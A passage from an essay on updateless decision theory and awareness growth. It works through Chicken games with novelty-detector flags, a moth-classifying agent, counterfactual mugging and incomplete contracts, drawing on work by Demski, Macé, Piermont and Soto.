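But the updateless Alice dares only while qv is greater than −1. If she thought she would lose 30 instead of 10 by daring against the undescribed type, qv would be −1.5, and her policy from the start would be to swerve after a flag. That choice depends on her guess about something she cannot describe, as the moth agent's choice did when it guessed how bad it would be to release an unknown species.

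A more selective detector, one that flagged dares by the undescribed type but never dares by a normal predictor, would also help Alice. She could then swerve after flagged dares and dare after all others. A normal predictor would know that it could not get her to swerve, so it would swerve itself. She would lose only 1 against the undescribed type, an average of 0.05 per game. The flag still would not change her policy, because she would have chosen to swerve after flags before the game began.

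### Flags that are ordinary evidence

An agent may have a catch-all but no instructions for flags. Suppose engineers install the detector after the moth agent has chosen its policy. The agent had already assigned probability 0.01 to "none of the hundred", and a flag would raise this to 0.16. In Steele and Stefánsson's terms, the agent did not plan for this learning experience but is familiar with its content.

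The flag gives the agent more reason to believe a possibility it was already aware of, but it doesn't add a new one. An agent that set a new prior whenever something became more probable would not be updateless. The agent has no instruction for responding to flags, but it can use its existing prior to work out how it should have responded if it had known there would be any. For moths, the answer is to defer, as if the agent had conditioned on the flag. For Alice, with *q* at 0.05 and *v* at −10, the answer is to dare.

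An example from Demski and colleagues shows how an updateless agent can still use evidence. In their variation on counterfactual mugging, Omega asks the agent for $10 if a coin lands heads. If it lands tails, Omega pays the agent $100, provided the agent would have paid on heads. The coin's bias is unknown, with every possible bias equally likely, and Omega lets the agent watch some practice tosses first.

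In one version, Omega predicts what the agent would do after seeing those practice tosses. The agent should then use them to estimate the chance of heads, and pay only if the estimate is below 10/11. For example, it should pay if nine of ten tosses landed heads, which gives an estimate of 10/12, but refuse if all ten did, which gives 11/12.

In the other version, Omega considers every series of practice tosses the agent might have seen, and pays out with a probability equal to the overall chance that the agent would hand over the $10. The agent should then pay no matter which tosses it saw, as if the coin were fair. An updateless agent therefore takes account of the evidence when Omega does so in its prediction.

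A flag can serve the same purpose as the practice tosses. If it appears before the predictor acts and the predictor takes it as given, Alice's best policy may depend on it in the ordinary way. But in the flagged game, the normal predictor does not take the flag as given, because whether the flag appears depends on the predictor's own move.

### A flag that first brings the catch-all to mind

The moth agent might also begin without a catch-all. Its probabilities for the hundred species add up to 1, and it doesn't consider that a moth might belong to none of them until a flag arrives.

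It is debatable whether the agent's awareness has grown. The agent could already deny that the moth belonged to each individual species, so in one sense it had the concepts needed to think that the moth belonged to none of the hundred. But its model contained no state in which all the denials were true together, and it would have treated their conjunction as a contradiction. Under Steele and Stefánsson's test, the agent was unaware of this catch-all possibility because it could not have factored it into a decision without further reflection. On that view, the flag expanded the agent's awareness without anyone describing the new moth.

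An open-minded agent may then reconsider its policy, and this is the clearest way for a bare flag to license a change. Suppose Alice thought every predictor was normal until a flag made her realise there might be a kind she had not thought of. She now has to decide what *q* and *v* should have been at the start. The flag does not supply these values, so she has to get them from elsewhere. If she settles on 0.05 and −10, she keeps daring. If she settles on 0.2 and −10, daring is worth −2 and she should switch to swerving after a flag.

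She also has to avoid counting the flag twice. If she concludes from the flag that undescribed predictors must be common and builds that into her prior, it is no longer the prior she should have held before seeing the flag. This mistake is hard to avoid in practice, because the event that made her think of undescribed predictors may also be her only evidence of how common they are. General principles of the kind Macé and colleagues want would help, because she could apply them without referring to what she has just seen. But an even split between "normal" and "something else" is no better founded than a three-way split between "normal", "something else that dares" and "something else that swerves".

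An agent can think of the catch-all for the first time only once. After that, it expects further flags and can plan for them. An engineer who gives a system the answer "unknown" has probably supplied the catch-all before the first flag, so no flag would bring it to mind for the first time. The case better fits an agent that gets a warning from a detector it did not know about.

### Permission given in advance

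An agent can also prepare for discoveries that it cannot describe. The moth agent's policy might include two instructions:

1. If a photograph gets a flag, keep the moth and write to the museum.
2. If the museum describes a new species, set a new prior over the longer list, and follow whichever policy would have been best by that prior at the start.

The first instruction is a contingent plan in Piermont's sense, because the agent can describe both its condition and its action. The second has a describable condition but doesn't specify an action. It is like Hal telling his mother to buy whichever phone he asks for in six months. That instruction postpones his choice, whereas a contingent plan would settle it today.

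In simple cases, the agent can turn the second instruction into a contingent plan. If its only options are to keep or release a moth, it can write "keep the moth if the new prior favours keeping it, and otherwise release it", which covers every result without describing any species. This does not work if the museum might suggest something the agent has never thought of doing, such as photographing the moth in ultraviolet light. The agent cannot list that action in advance, so it has to leave its later self some discretion.

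An agent with such an instruction does change its policy when it follows the instruction, even though it is doing what it always said it would do. A policy maps observations to actions, and at the start the agent could not have written down the museum's description or every action that might follow from it. Following the unchanged instruction therefore changes that mapping. An open-mindedly updateless agent in effect follows such a rule for every discovery, whether or not a flag came first.

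For the earlier agent to approve the rule on its merits, it needs some estimate of what discoveries are worth. *Unintended Consequences* shows how an agent might make one. It gives each action *a* a probability ξ(a) of producing a surprise that the agent cannot explain, and it uses a single number v\* for the value of learning something unforeseeable. If V(a) stands for the value of the action when there is no such surprise, the total is

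ξ(a)v\* + (1 − ξ(a))V(a)

The agent cannot predict what discovery would overturn its view of the world, but it can guess how likely such a discovery is and how much it would gain from one. Suppose writing to the museum about a flagged moth has a 0.16 chance of leading to a discovery worth v\* and a payoff of −1 otherwise. Its expected value is then 0.16v\* − 0.84, so writing is better than an alternative that is worth 0 and reveals nothing if v\* is above 5.25. Here v\* plays the same role for discoveries as *v* did for the undescribed predictor, but it measures the benefit of finding something out instead of the harm of running into it.

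The agent might also have reasons to withhold permission. Macé and colleagues think that an open-minded agent would want to become closed-minded only if at least one of three things were true:

- Staying open-minded takes more computation.
- The agent expects that it could end up with beliefs or preferences it does not now endorse.
- Others treat the two kinds of agent differently.

They leave a full analysis for later, because it would require a model of what an agent believes about its own future beliefs.

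An agent with such doubts could limit the permission by agreeing to revise its policy only when the detector has flagged a photograph and the museum has then described the moth. This would stop the agent from reconsidering everything whenever somebody mentioned an imaginary moth, but it would also rule out revision when the detector misses a real one. If a moth of species 101 passed for species 40, the agent could not revise its policy even if an entomologist noticed the mistake.

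### Learning which prior to use

So far, the agent has trusted its prior except where awareness growth showed the prior had left something out. Demski's 2024 essay on updateless decision theory (UDT), *In Defense of Open-Minded UDT*, argues that an agent may also need to learn which prior it should have been using. If so, a flag might be evidence against the prior itself, even when the agent already had a catch-all.

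The essay begins with a version of counterfactual mugging in which Omega returns every week to ask for another $100, always based on the same original coin toss. The usual updateless agent keeps paying forever, because if the bargain was good once, it is equally good every week. Demski suspects that many people would start to feel foolish by about the hundredth week.

The deeper problem is how the agent gets the right prior. Decision theorists normally give it the probabilities stated in the puzzle. A realistic agent has to learn what sort of world it is in, so it needs a broad prior that gives some weight to strange worlds. Suppose it began with a 50 per cent chance of ending up in "Lizard World", where lizards richly reward anyone whose policy is to update in the ordinary way. It ends up on Earth and knows this, but it still judges policies from its prior. If the lizards' reward is large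 enough, it will therefore refuse Omega's bargain on Earth because of a reward from lizards that do not exist. An agent that updates in the ordinary way would stop considering the lizards once it learned that it was on Earth.

A reader commented on the essay that some imaginary worlds might reward the opposite behaviour, cancelling out the influence of the others. Demski agreed that the original claim, that such an agent probably would not learn, was too strong. The weaker claim was that imaginary worlds would often influence the agent more than its knowledge of its own world would.

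Demski considers, but does not quite endorse, one remedy in which the agent updates on evidence after a delay. The agent always remains updateless about recent events, but it eventually accepts every fact. It would pay Omega for a while and then stop.

Demski imagines a critic who objects that an updateless agent departs from what looks best in its present situation only when it has a good reason, and that making it update would mean ignoring that reason. The critic adds that the agent would then no longer act consistently over time and would have an incentive to make itself updateless again. Demski replies that what seems a good reason according to the prior is a good reason only if the prior is good. Demski also says that no known theorem shows that updateless agents would want to stay updateless.

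Demski and colleagues have since sketched such theorems. The simplest concerns an agent that compares whole policies, in a world where results depend only on its outward behaviour. For any policy in which the agent modifies itself, another policy produces the same behaviour without self-modification. The two policies have the same expected utility, so the agent never strictly prefers to modify itself. This weakens the reply about the missing theorem but not the main point, because the theorem uses expected utility under the agent's own prior and doesn't establish whether that prior is any good. Demski and colleagues say that an agent which has not had time to think may start from almost arbitrary beliefs.

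The critic also insists that an agent has no choice but to trust its own prior, since that is the most accurate description of the world it can give. Demski answers that Alice can believe Bob's opinions are more accurate than hers without knowing what they are. He then imagines programmers who have narrowed down the right prior for an AI system to two candidates but cannot tell which is correct. They would want the system to use the correct prior if it could work out which one that was, rather than act forever on an even mixture of the two. Demski argues that people are in the same position because they are still finding out which prior they endorse.

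The flagged game shows what difference this would make. Suppose Alice has two candidate priors, one that sets *q* at 0.05 and another that sets it at 0.25. She gives them weights of 0.8 and 0.2, and *v* is −10. Her averaged *q* is 0.09, so daring is worth −0.9 and her policy is to dare. If she follows this policy, a flag is five times as likely under the second prior as under the first. If she treats the flag as evidence about which prior is correct, the second prior's weight rises to about 0.56 and the averaged *q* to about 0.16. Daring is then worth about −1.6, so she swerves.

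Alice has used the flag only to choose between priors. She has not conditioned on it in the usual way, which would have made her certain that she was facing the undescribed type. If using the flag this way is legitimate, a single flag can change her policy without any awareness growth.

She probably cannot keep the two uses separate. A mixture of two priors is itself a prior, and an ordinary updateless agent would use 0.09 as its *q* and dare. Demski would reply that uncertainty about which prior to endorse differs from uncertainty about which predictor is present. But another reader objected in a comment on the essay that no general rule separates safe updates from unsafe ones, since others can exploit what an agent learns about its priors as easily as anything else it learns. The example supports this objection, because a normal predictor who knew how Alice would respond to a flag would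 dare. The flag would then be equally likely under both priors, so it would not be evidence for either.

She also needed the second prior in advance. A flag might give an agent reason to distrust its prior without suggesting a better one. The agent could still believe that the museum's opinions are better than its own, as Alice believes of Bob's, and that would be a reason to ask the museum.

*Geometric UDT* (Demski, 2025) offers a more definite procedure. In its example, an AI system does not know whether people value puppies or rainbows but will soon be able to find out. Making rainbows is worth 100 if people value rainbows, and making puppies is worth 90 if people value puppies. With even odds, learning the answer and acting on it is worth 95 on average, while always making rainbows is worth 50, so an updateless system chooses to learn the answer.

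The result changes if people care equally about what the system would have done had their values been different. Always making rainbows is then worth 200 if people value rainbows and nothing if they value puppies, an average of 100. Learning which one they value is still worth 95, so the system makes rainbows even after learning that people value puppies.

Demski proposes choosing a policy by bargaining among the agent's hypotheses. If the bargaining fails, the agent does what an ordinary updating agent would do. An agreement has to improve on this fallback, and the agent picks the policy that maximises the product of the improvements across hypotheses. The agent can then no longer ignore the possibility that people value puppies. Demski admits that the method works badly when two hypotheses imply exactly opposite preferences, because no policy can improve on the fallback under both.

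Something similar happens in the flagged game if the two hypotheses are that the predictor is normal and that it is the undescribed type. The fallback is to swerve after a flag, which gives −1 either way. Always daring would improve the result against a normal predictor by 1 but worsen it against the undescribed type by 9. No other policy does better than −1 against the undescribed type, so no trade between the hypotheses can improve the result under both. Alice therefore swerves after a flag and gets −1 on average, although always daring would have given her −0.5.

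## Flags and discoveries that an opponent can bring about

So far, Alice has made her discoveries by accident. But a predictor who knows how she responds to a discovery can cause one deliberately by daring. Moths have no motive to do this, so the problem concerns agents whose opponents can predict them.

### How a normal predictor profits from daring

Suppose Alice is open-minded and has never thought of crazy predictors, but once she does, she will decide that p(C) should have been 0.5 and swerve. A normal predictor foresees this and dares. The dare makes her think of crazy predictors, so she swerves, even though this predictor is normal. If the predictor had foreseen that she would dare even after thinking of crazy predictors, it would have swerved, and she would never have thought of them.

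Macé and colleagues call an agent "awareness growth-exploitable" if, for some priors and some type of adversary, two conditions hold:

1. That adversary's best policy makes the agent aware of something new.
2. Against that adversary, the policies the agent now considers best have a strictly lower expected utility than the ones it considered best before the discovery.

After the discovery, the agent calculates both expected utilities in the second condition. Alice meets the first condition because the normal predictor does best by daring. She meets the second because, against a normal predictor, her new policy of swerving gets −1, while her old policy of always daring gets 0.

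If Alice settled on a p(C) below 1/10, a normal predictor would gain nothing by surprising her, because she would keep daring. But the definition requires only that some prior lead to exploitation, so her way of choosing policies counts as exploitable even if her actual prior protects her.

### Why Alice cannot meet both standards

With p(C) at 0.5, her two policies compare as follows:

| Policy | Against a normal predictor | Against a crazy predictor | Average |
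|---|---|---|---|
| Always dare | 0 | −10 | −5 |
| Swerve when the predictor dares | −1 | −1 | −1 |

Ex-ante optimality depends on the last column, so it requires her to swerve. Unexploitability depends on the first column of numbers, so it requires her to dare. A policy that got 0 against normal predictors and −1 against crazy ones would meet both standards, but she can't follow such a policy, because she sees the same dare from either type and must respond to it the same way.

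Macé and colleagues describe the general pattern, in which an adversary can cause a discovery that changes the agent's mind in the adversary's favour. Changing its mind hurts the agent in the worlds where the adversary causes the discovery, but it is still the best policy from the outset, when the agent considers all possible worlds together.

A closed-minded agent is trivially unexploitable. Macé and colleagues also define a less drastic rule, unexploitable open-minded updatelessness. An agent following it revises its policy as an ex-ante optimal agent would, unless revising would make it exploitable. In that case it accepts only policies that it found acceptable before the discovery. The moth agent could still stop releasing species 101 under this rule, because no moth benefits from the change, but Alice would have to keep daring.

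### Whether exploitation is worth avoiding

Macé and colleagues prefer the ex-ante optimal version. They object that the unexploitable rule can leave an agent with only policies it considers inferior. The rule allows Alice only to dare, which she now values at −5, even though swerving is worth −1. She could easily end up in this position, since meeting a crazy predictor is enough to make her aware that they exist. Macé and colleagues conclude that the rule puts too much weight on avoiding exploitation, and that if Alice endorses her new prior and insists on ex-ante optimal policies, she has to accept that others will sometimes exploit her.

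Their objection is strongest when exploiters are rare. If p(C) were 0.99, a normal predictor could exploit Alice in only one game in a hundred, which would lower her average payoff by 0.01 per game. To avoid this, she would have to dare under the unexploitable rule, with an expected payoff of −9.9 instead of −1. The rule is the same however unlikely exploitation is. When p(C) is 0.11, though, daring is worth −1.1, so the protection reduces her expected payoff by only 0.1.

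The case for the ex-ante optimal version is weaker if the predictor can influence the new prior. Swerving is optimal only under the prior Alice adopts after the discovery. If she always splits her probability evenly among the types she can think of, anyone who gets her to imagine a predictor that always dares can raise p(C) from 0 to 0.5. If she considers how common such predictors are likely to be and settles on 0.05, the same discovery doesn't change her policy. The defence therefore needs good principles for setting priors, and Macé and colleagues leave open what those are. In a comment on *In Defense of Open-Minded UDT*, one of them explains that reflection on those principles was meant to be a second way of revising a prior. An opponent with a persuasive argument for the even split could then change Alice's policy without telling her of any new possibility.

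The value of p(C) that Alice should use can also depend on her own policy. She can't affect the number of crazy predictors, since by definition they dare whatever her policy is, but other opponents might commit to daring because they expect agents like her to give way. Suppose 5 per cent of opponents would always dare, and another 25 per cent commit to daring only while she has a reputation for giving way. If she counts all the committed opponents she meets, p(C) is 0.30, daring seems to be worth −3, and she swerves. But if she were known for daring, the 25 per cent would not commit, and daring would be worth −0.5. To choose the best policy from the outset, she needs the share of committed opponents that each policy would produce, which she can't find by counting the opponents she meets under just one policy.

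### Inquiring before responding to a flag

Alice's trouble is that she can't tell one dare from another, so it may help her to find out more before she moves. In the flagged game, with a prior *q* of 0.05 for the undescribed type and *v* at −10, daring after a flag was worth −0.5 and swerving was worth −1. Suppose Alice can now also make an inquiry after a flag, perhaps by asking someone who has met more predictors, and that doing so lowers her payoff by 0.2.

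If the inquiry reveals which type she faces, her policy is to dare if the predictor is normal and swerve if it is the undescribed type. A normal predictor knows that the inquiry would expose it and that she would then dare, so it swerves. She gets 0 and has no flag to investigate. Against the undescribed type, the inquiry takes 0.2 from her payoff and swerving takes another 1. With the same prior, her average is 0.95 × 0 + 0.05 × (−1.2) = −0.06. False alarms would lower this only slightly, to about −0.07 if the detector also flagged 5 per cent of the games in which a normal predictor swerved.

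Suppose instead that Alice's inquiry reveals only that some predictors are crazy, not whether this one is. She can now describe the type that her catch-all covered, and she decides that its prior should have been 0.2. If she swerves after the inquiry, normal predictors foresee it and dare, so in every game she loses 0.2 by inquiring and 1 by swerving, for a total of −1.2. If she dares, normal predictors swerve, and her average by the new prior is 0.8 × 0 + 0.2 × (−10.2) = −2.04. An open-minded Alice therefore swerves. She is also exploitable, because a normal predictor can dare, let her inquiry make her aware of crazy predictors, and leave her with −1.2, when she would have got 0 against it by daring.

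The value of −1.2 is calculated under the new prior and −0.5 under the old one, so comparing them directly would be misleading. The table gives the value of every response under both priors.

| Response to a flag | Value with prior 0.05 | Value with prior 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Dare without inquiring | −0.5 | −2 |
| Swerve without inquiring | −1 | −1 |
| Inquire, learn the type, swerve only if it is crazy | −0.06 | −0.24 |
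| Inquire, learn only that crazy predictors exist, swerve | −1.2 | −1.2 |
| Inquire, learn only that crazy predictors exist, dare | −0.51 | −2.04 |

If Alice had not inquired, she would have kept her old prior and dared. The less informative inquiry therefore lowered her expected payoff from −0.5 to −1.2 under the old prior, but raised it from −2 to −1.2 under the new one. She should be glad she asked only if the new prior is the right one, and the inquiry does not establish that. An inquiry that reveals the type is better than every other response under both priors.

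Such an inquiry can work even if it usually fails. Suppose it reveals the predictor's type with probability *r*, and otherwise only makes Alice aware of crazy predictors, after which she swerves. Suppose also that the predictor's payoffs mirror hers and that it cannot foresee whether the inquiry will succeed. A normal predictor that dares is found out and crashes with probability *r*, so it expects −10*r*, while swerving gets it −1. It therefore dares only if *r* is below 0.1. An inquiry that succeeds one time in five would deter it, and Alice would again average −0.06.

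### Flags raised or suppressed on purpose

People can craft inputs that make a novelty detector flag something familiar or miss something new. When an opponent can do this, Alice should treat a flag as partly a result of the opponent's choices, and judge each response to a flag by how often it would lead opponents to produce flags.

The selective detector described earlier flags a dare only when it comes from the undescribed type. With it, Alice averaged −0.05 by swerving after flagged dares and daring otherwise. Suppose a share *g* of normal predictors can raise the same flag. They dare and raise it, so she swerves and loses 1 each time, and her average becomes −(0.05 + 0.95*g*). Once *g* is above about 0.47, she would do better to always dare. If all normal predictors can raise flags and the undescribed type can suppress them, she swerves against the normal predictors and crashes into the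 undescribed type. That averages −1.45, which is worse than always daring or always swerving.

Investigating flags works better, as long as opponents cannot also interfere with the inquiry. A normal predictor gains nothing by raising a flag if the inquiry will expose it, and at worst it can waste her money. If every normal predictor swerved but raised a flag out of spite, she would average about −0.25, still better than the −0.5 she gets by ignoring flags.

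An opponent could exploit a similar weakness in the moth agent. Ninety extra flags in 10,000 photographs, caused by a dusty lens, were enough to convince it that its list was incomplete. Somebody who raised that many flags on purpose would mislead it in the same way.

Under the cautious arrangement, the agent may revise its policy only after both a flag and a description from the museum, so anyone who could suppress the flag could prevent the revision, however good the description was. It would be safer to let a description the agent can check be enough to justify the revision, and to use flags only to decide which moths to send.

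### Keeping a useful option secret

The predictor gains by making Alice aware of something, but people can also gain by keeping someone unaware. In an example from Piermont, Hal's mother, Avril, wants to hire him to write a program over the summer. The best language for the job depends on which of two states holds, and they will learn this only later. Hal knows C++, which suits state 1, and Java, which suits state 2. Avril knows that a third language, Haskell, would be best in state 2. But she expects that if Hal heard of it, he would realise how much else he might not know, and would place more value on keeping his summer free to develop his own app.

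Piermont works through a numerical version with unnamed options. If we give three of them the names from the story, the payoffs are:

| | C++ | Java | Haskell |
|---|---|---|---|
| Avril, state 1 | 4 | 1 | 3 |
| Avril, state 2 | 1 | 3 | 4 |
| Hal, state 1 | 3 | 1 | 2 |
| Hal, state 2 | 4 | 3 | 5 |

Avril thinks the states are equally likely, and she can add a payment that is worth as much to Hal as it costs her. While Hal knows only two languages, he values his freedom at 3 in state 1 and 4 in state 2, and he accepts any contract that matches these values. Once he has heard of Haskell, he wants 6 in state 1 and 5 in state 2.

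| Contract | Payment to Hal | Hal's payoff in states 1 and 2 | Avril's average | Does Hal accept? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C++ in state 1, Java in state 2 | 1 in state 2 | 3 and 4 | 3 | Yes |
| C++ in state 1, Haskell in state 2 | None | 3 and 5 | 4 | No |
| C++ in state 1, Haskell in state 2 | 3 in state 1 | 6 and 5 | 2.5 | Yes |

Avril does best with the first contract, so she doesn't mention Haskell. The second contract would leave both of them better off in state 2 and neither worse off in state 1, but Hal would reject it because reading it would make him want more.

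Hal's higher demand is reasonable. Piermont's model contains a fourth option worth 6 to him in state 1, so he would be right to suspect that he had missed something that good. Piermont also proves that if the agent accepts a contract that leaves out an option both sides would prefer in exactly the same states, the agent must be aware of his unawareness. If Hal believed he had thought of everything, hearing of Haskell would raise his demand by no more than Haskell was worth to him, and Avril could safely offer it.

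She can avoid this problem with an incomplete contract, which specifies C++ for state 1 and leaves state 2 for later negotiation. Hal accepts because he still wants only 3 in state 1. If state 2 occurs, she proposes Haskell, which gives him the 5 he then wants. She averages 4.

The blank clause is rather like a flag, because Hal could infer from it that something outside his awareness matters in state 2, but not what that something is. Piermont agrees that Hal might reasonably read it this way and ask for more, but leaves the analysis to later work. With these numbers, each extra unit Hal demanded in state 1 would leave Avril half a unit worse off on average. The blank clause would therefore be better for her than concealment only if it raised his demand by less than 2.

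Hal loses a good offer because Avril can predict that a discovery would make him warier of committing himself. If she also controlled a detector Hal relied on, she would have a reason to hide its flags from him.

### Learning and strategic protection

Alice and Hal would both sometimes do better if their choices depended less on what they found out. In *Updatelessness doesn't solve most problems*, Soto (2024) argues that this tension is general and that updateless agents do not escape it. Soto was responding to the claim that superintelligent AI systems would avoid conflict with each other just by being updateless.

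An agent that lets a later action depend on information can respond better to the world, but anyone who can predict the dependence may be able to exploit it. A Chicken player can avoid this by committing to dare before she learns anything about her opponent, but he may reason the same way. If both commit early because each thinks the other will probably give way, they crash.

An agent cannot solve this by learning everything and then deciding which information to use. Others can exploit that decision if it depends on what the agent has learned, and if it doesn't, the agent is being updateless and gets no benefit from the information.

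Eliezer Yudkowsky, who helped originate this family of decision theories, replied that updatelessness does not mean refusing to learn or fearing information. An updateless agent reacts to new information as its past self would have wanted, so it should never need to stay ignorant unless another agent is punishing it for knowing something. Soto agreed, and said that the essay's picture of agents "scared" of learning was a caricature for lay readers. The trade-off is about whether an action should depend on a piece of information, and an agent can know something without letting it affect the action.

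This answers Yudkowsky's complaint but leaves a disagreement about how well such agents would coordinate with each other. Soto argues that no rule independent of an agent's beliefs settles when to allow the dependence. Two updateless Alices with priors of 0.05 and 0.2 for the undescribed type can see the same flag and follow opposite policies. Agents who start from different priors may therefore fail to coordinate, and they have to choose their policies before they know whether they will succeed. Greater intelligence might not help, because the problem gets harder as the players get smarter, just as a Go program that improves finds it easier to beat a human but no easier to beat a copy of itself.

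Soto thinks open-minded updatelessness doesn't remove the trade-off, and only explores which partial commitments seem good given what people now know about game theory. A defender replied that if an agent knows of a specific reason why staying open-minded would harm it, such as an opponent who would punish it, open-minded updatelessness can itself recommend a commitment to stop revising. If the agent knows of no such reason, the defender argued, it would be arbitrary to assume that staying open-minded does more harm than good. This second argument is less convincing for an agent aware of its unawareness, since it may suspect that opponents could exploit it in ways it has not thought of. But it may equally suspect that it would regret ignoring some discoveries, so suspicion alone does not favour either policy.

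Another commenter proposed that agents should update on the results of their own computations but not on their observations, so that they would never have a reason to avoid thinking clearly. Soto doubted that the two can be sharply separated, and pointed out that other agents might still try to exploit the results of an agent's computations. The commenter accepted that such an agent would lose something in some situations, but preferred this to the complications of ignoring one's own reasoning.

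A novelty-detection flag makes it hard to separate what Alice observes from what she works out by reasoning. The predictor's dare is an observation, but the detector computes a score from it, and Alice may then think of crazy predictors by reasoning about why anyone would make such a dare. If she accepts every conclusion she reaches by reasoning, an opponent can still influence her by choosing what she has to reason about.
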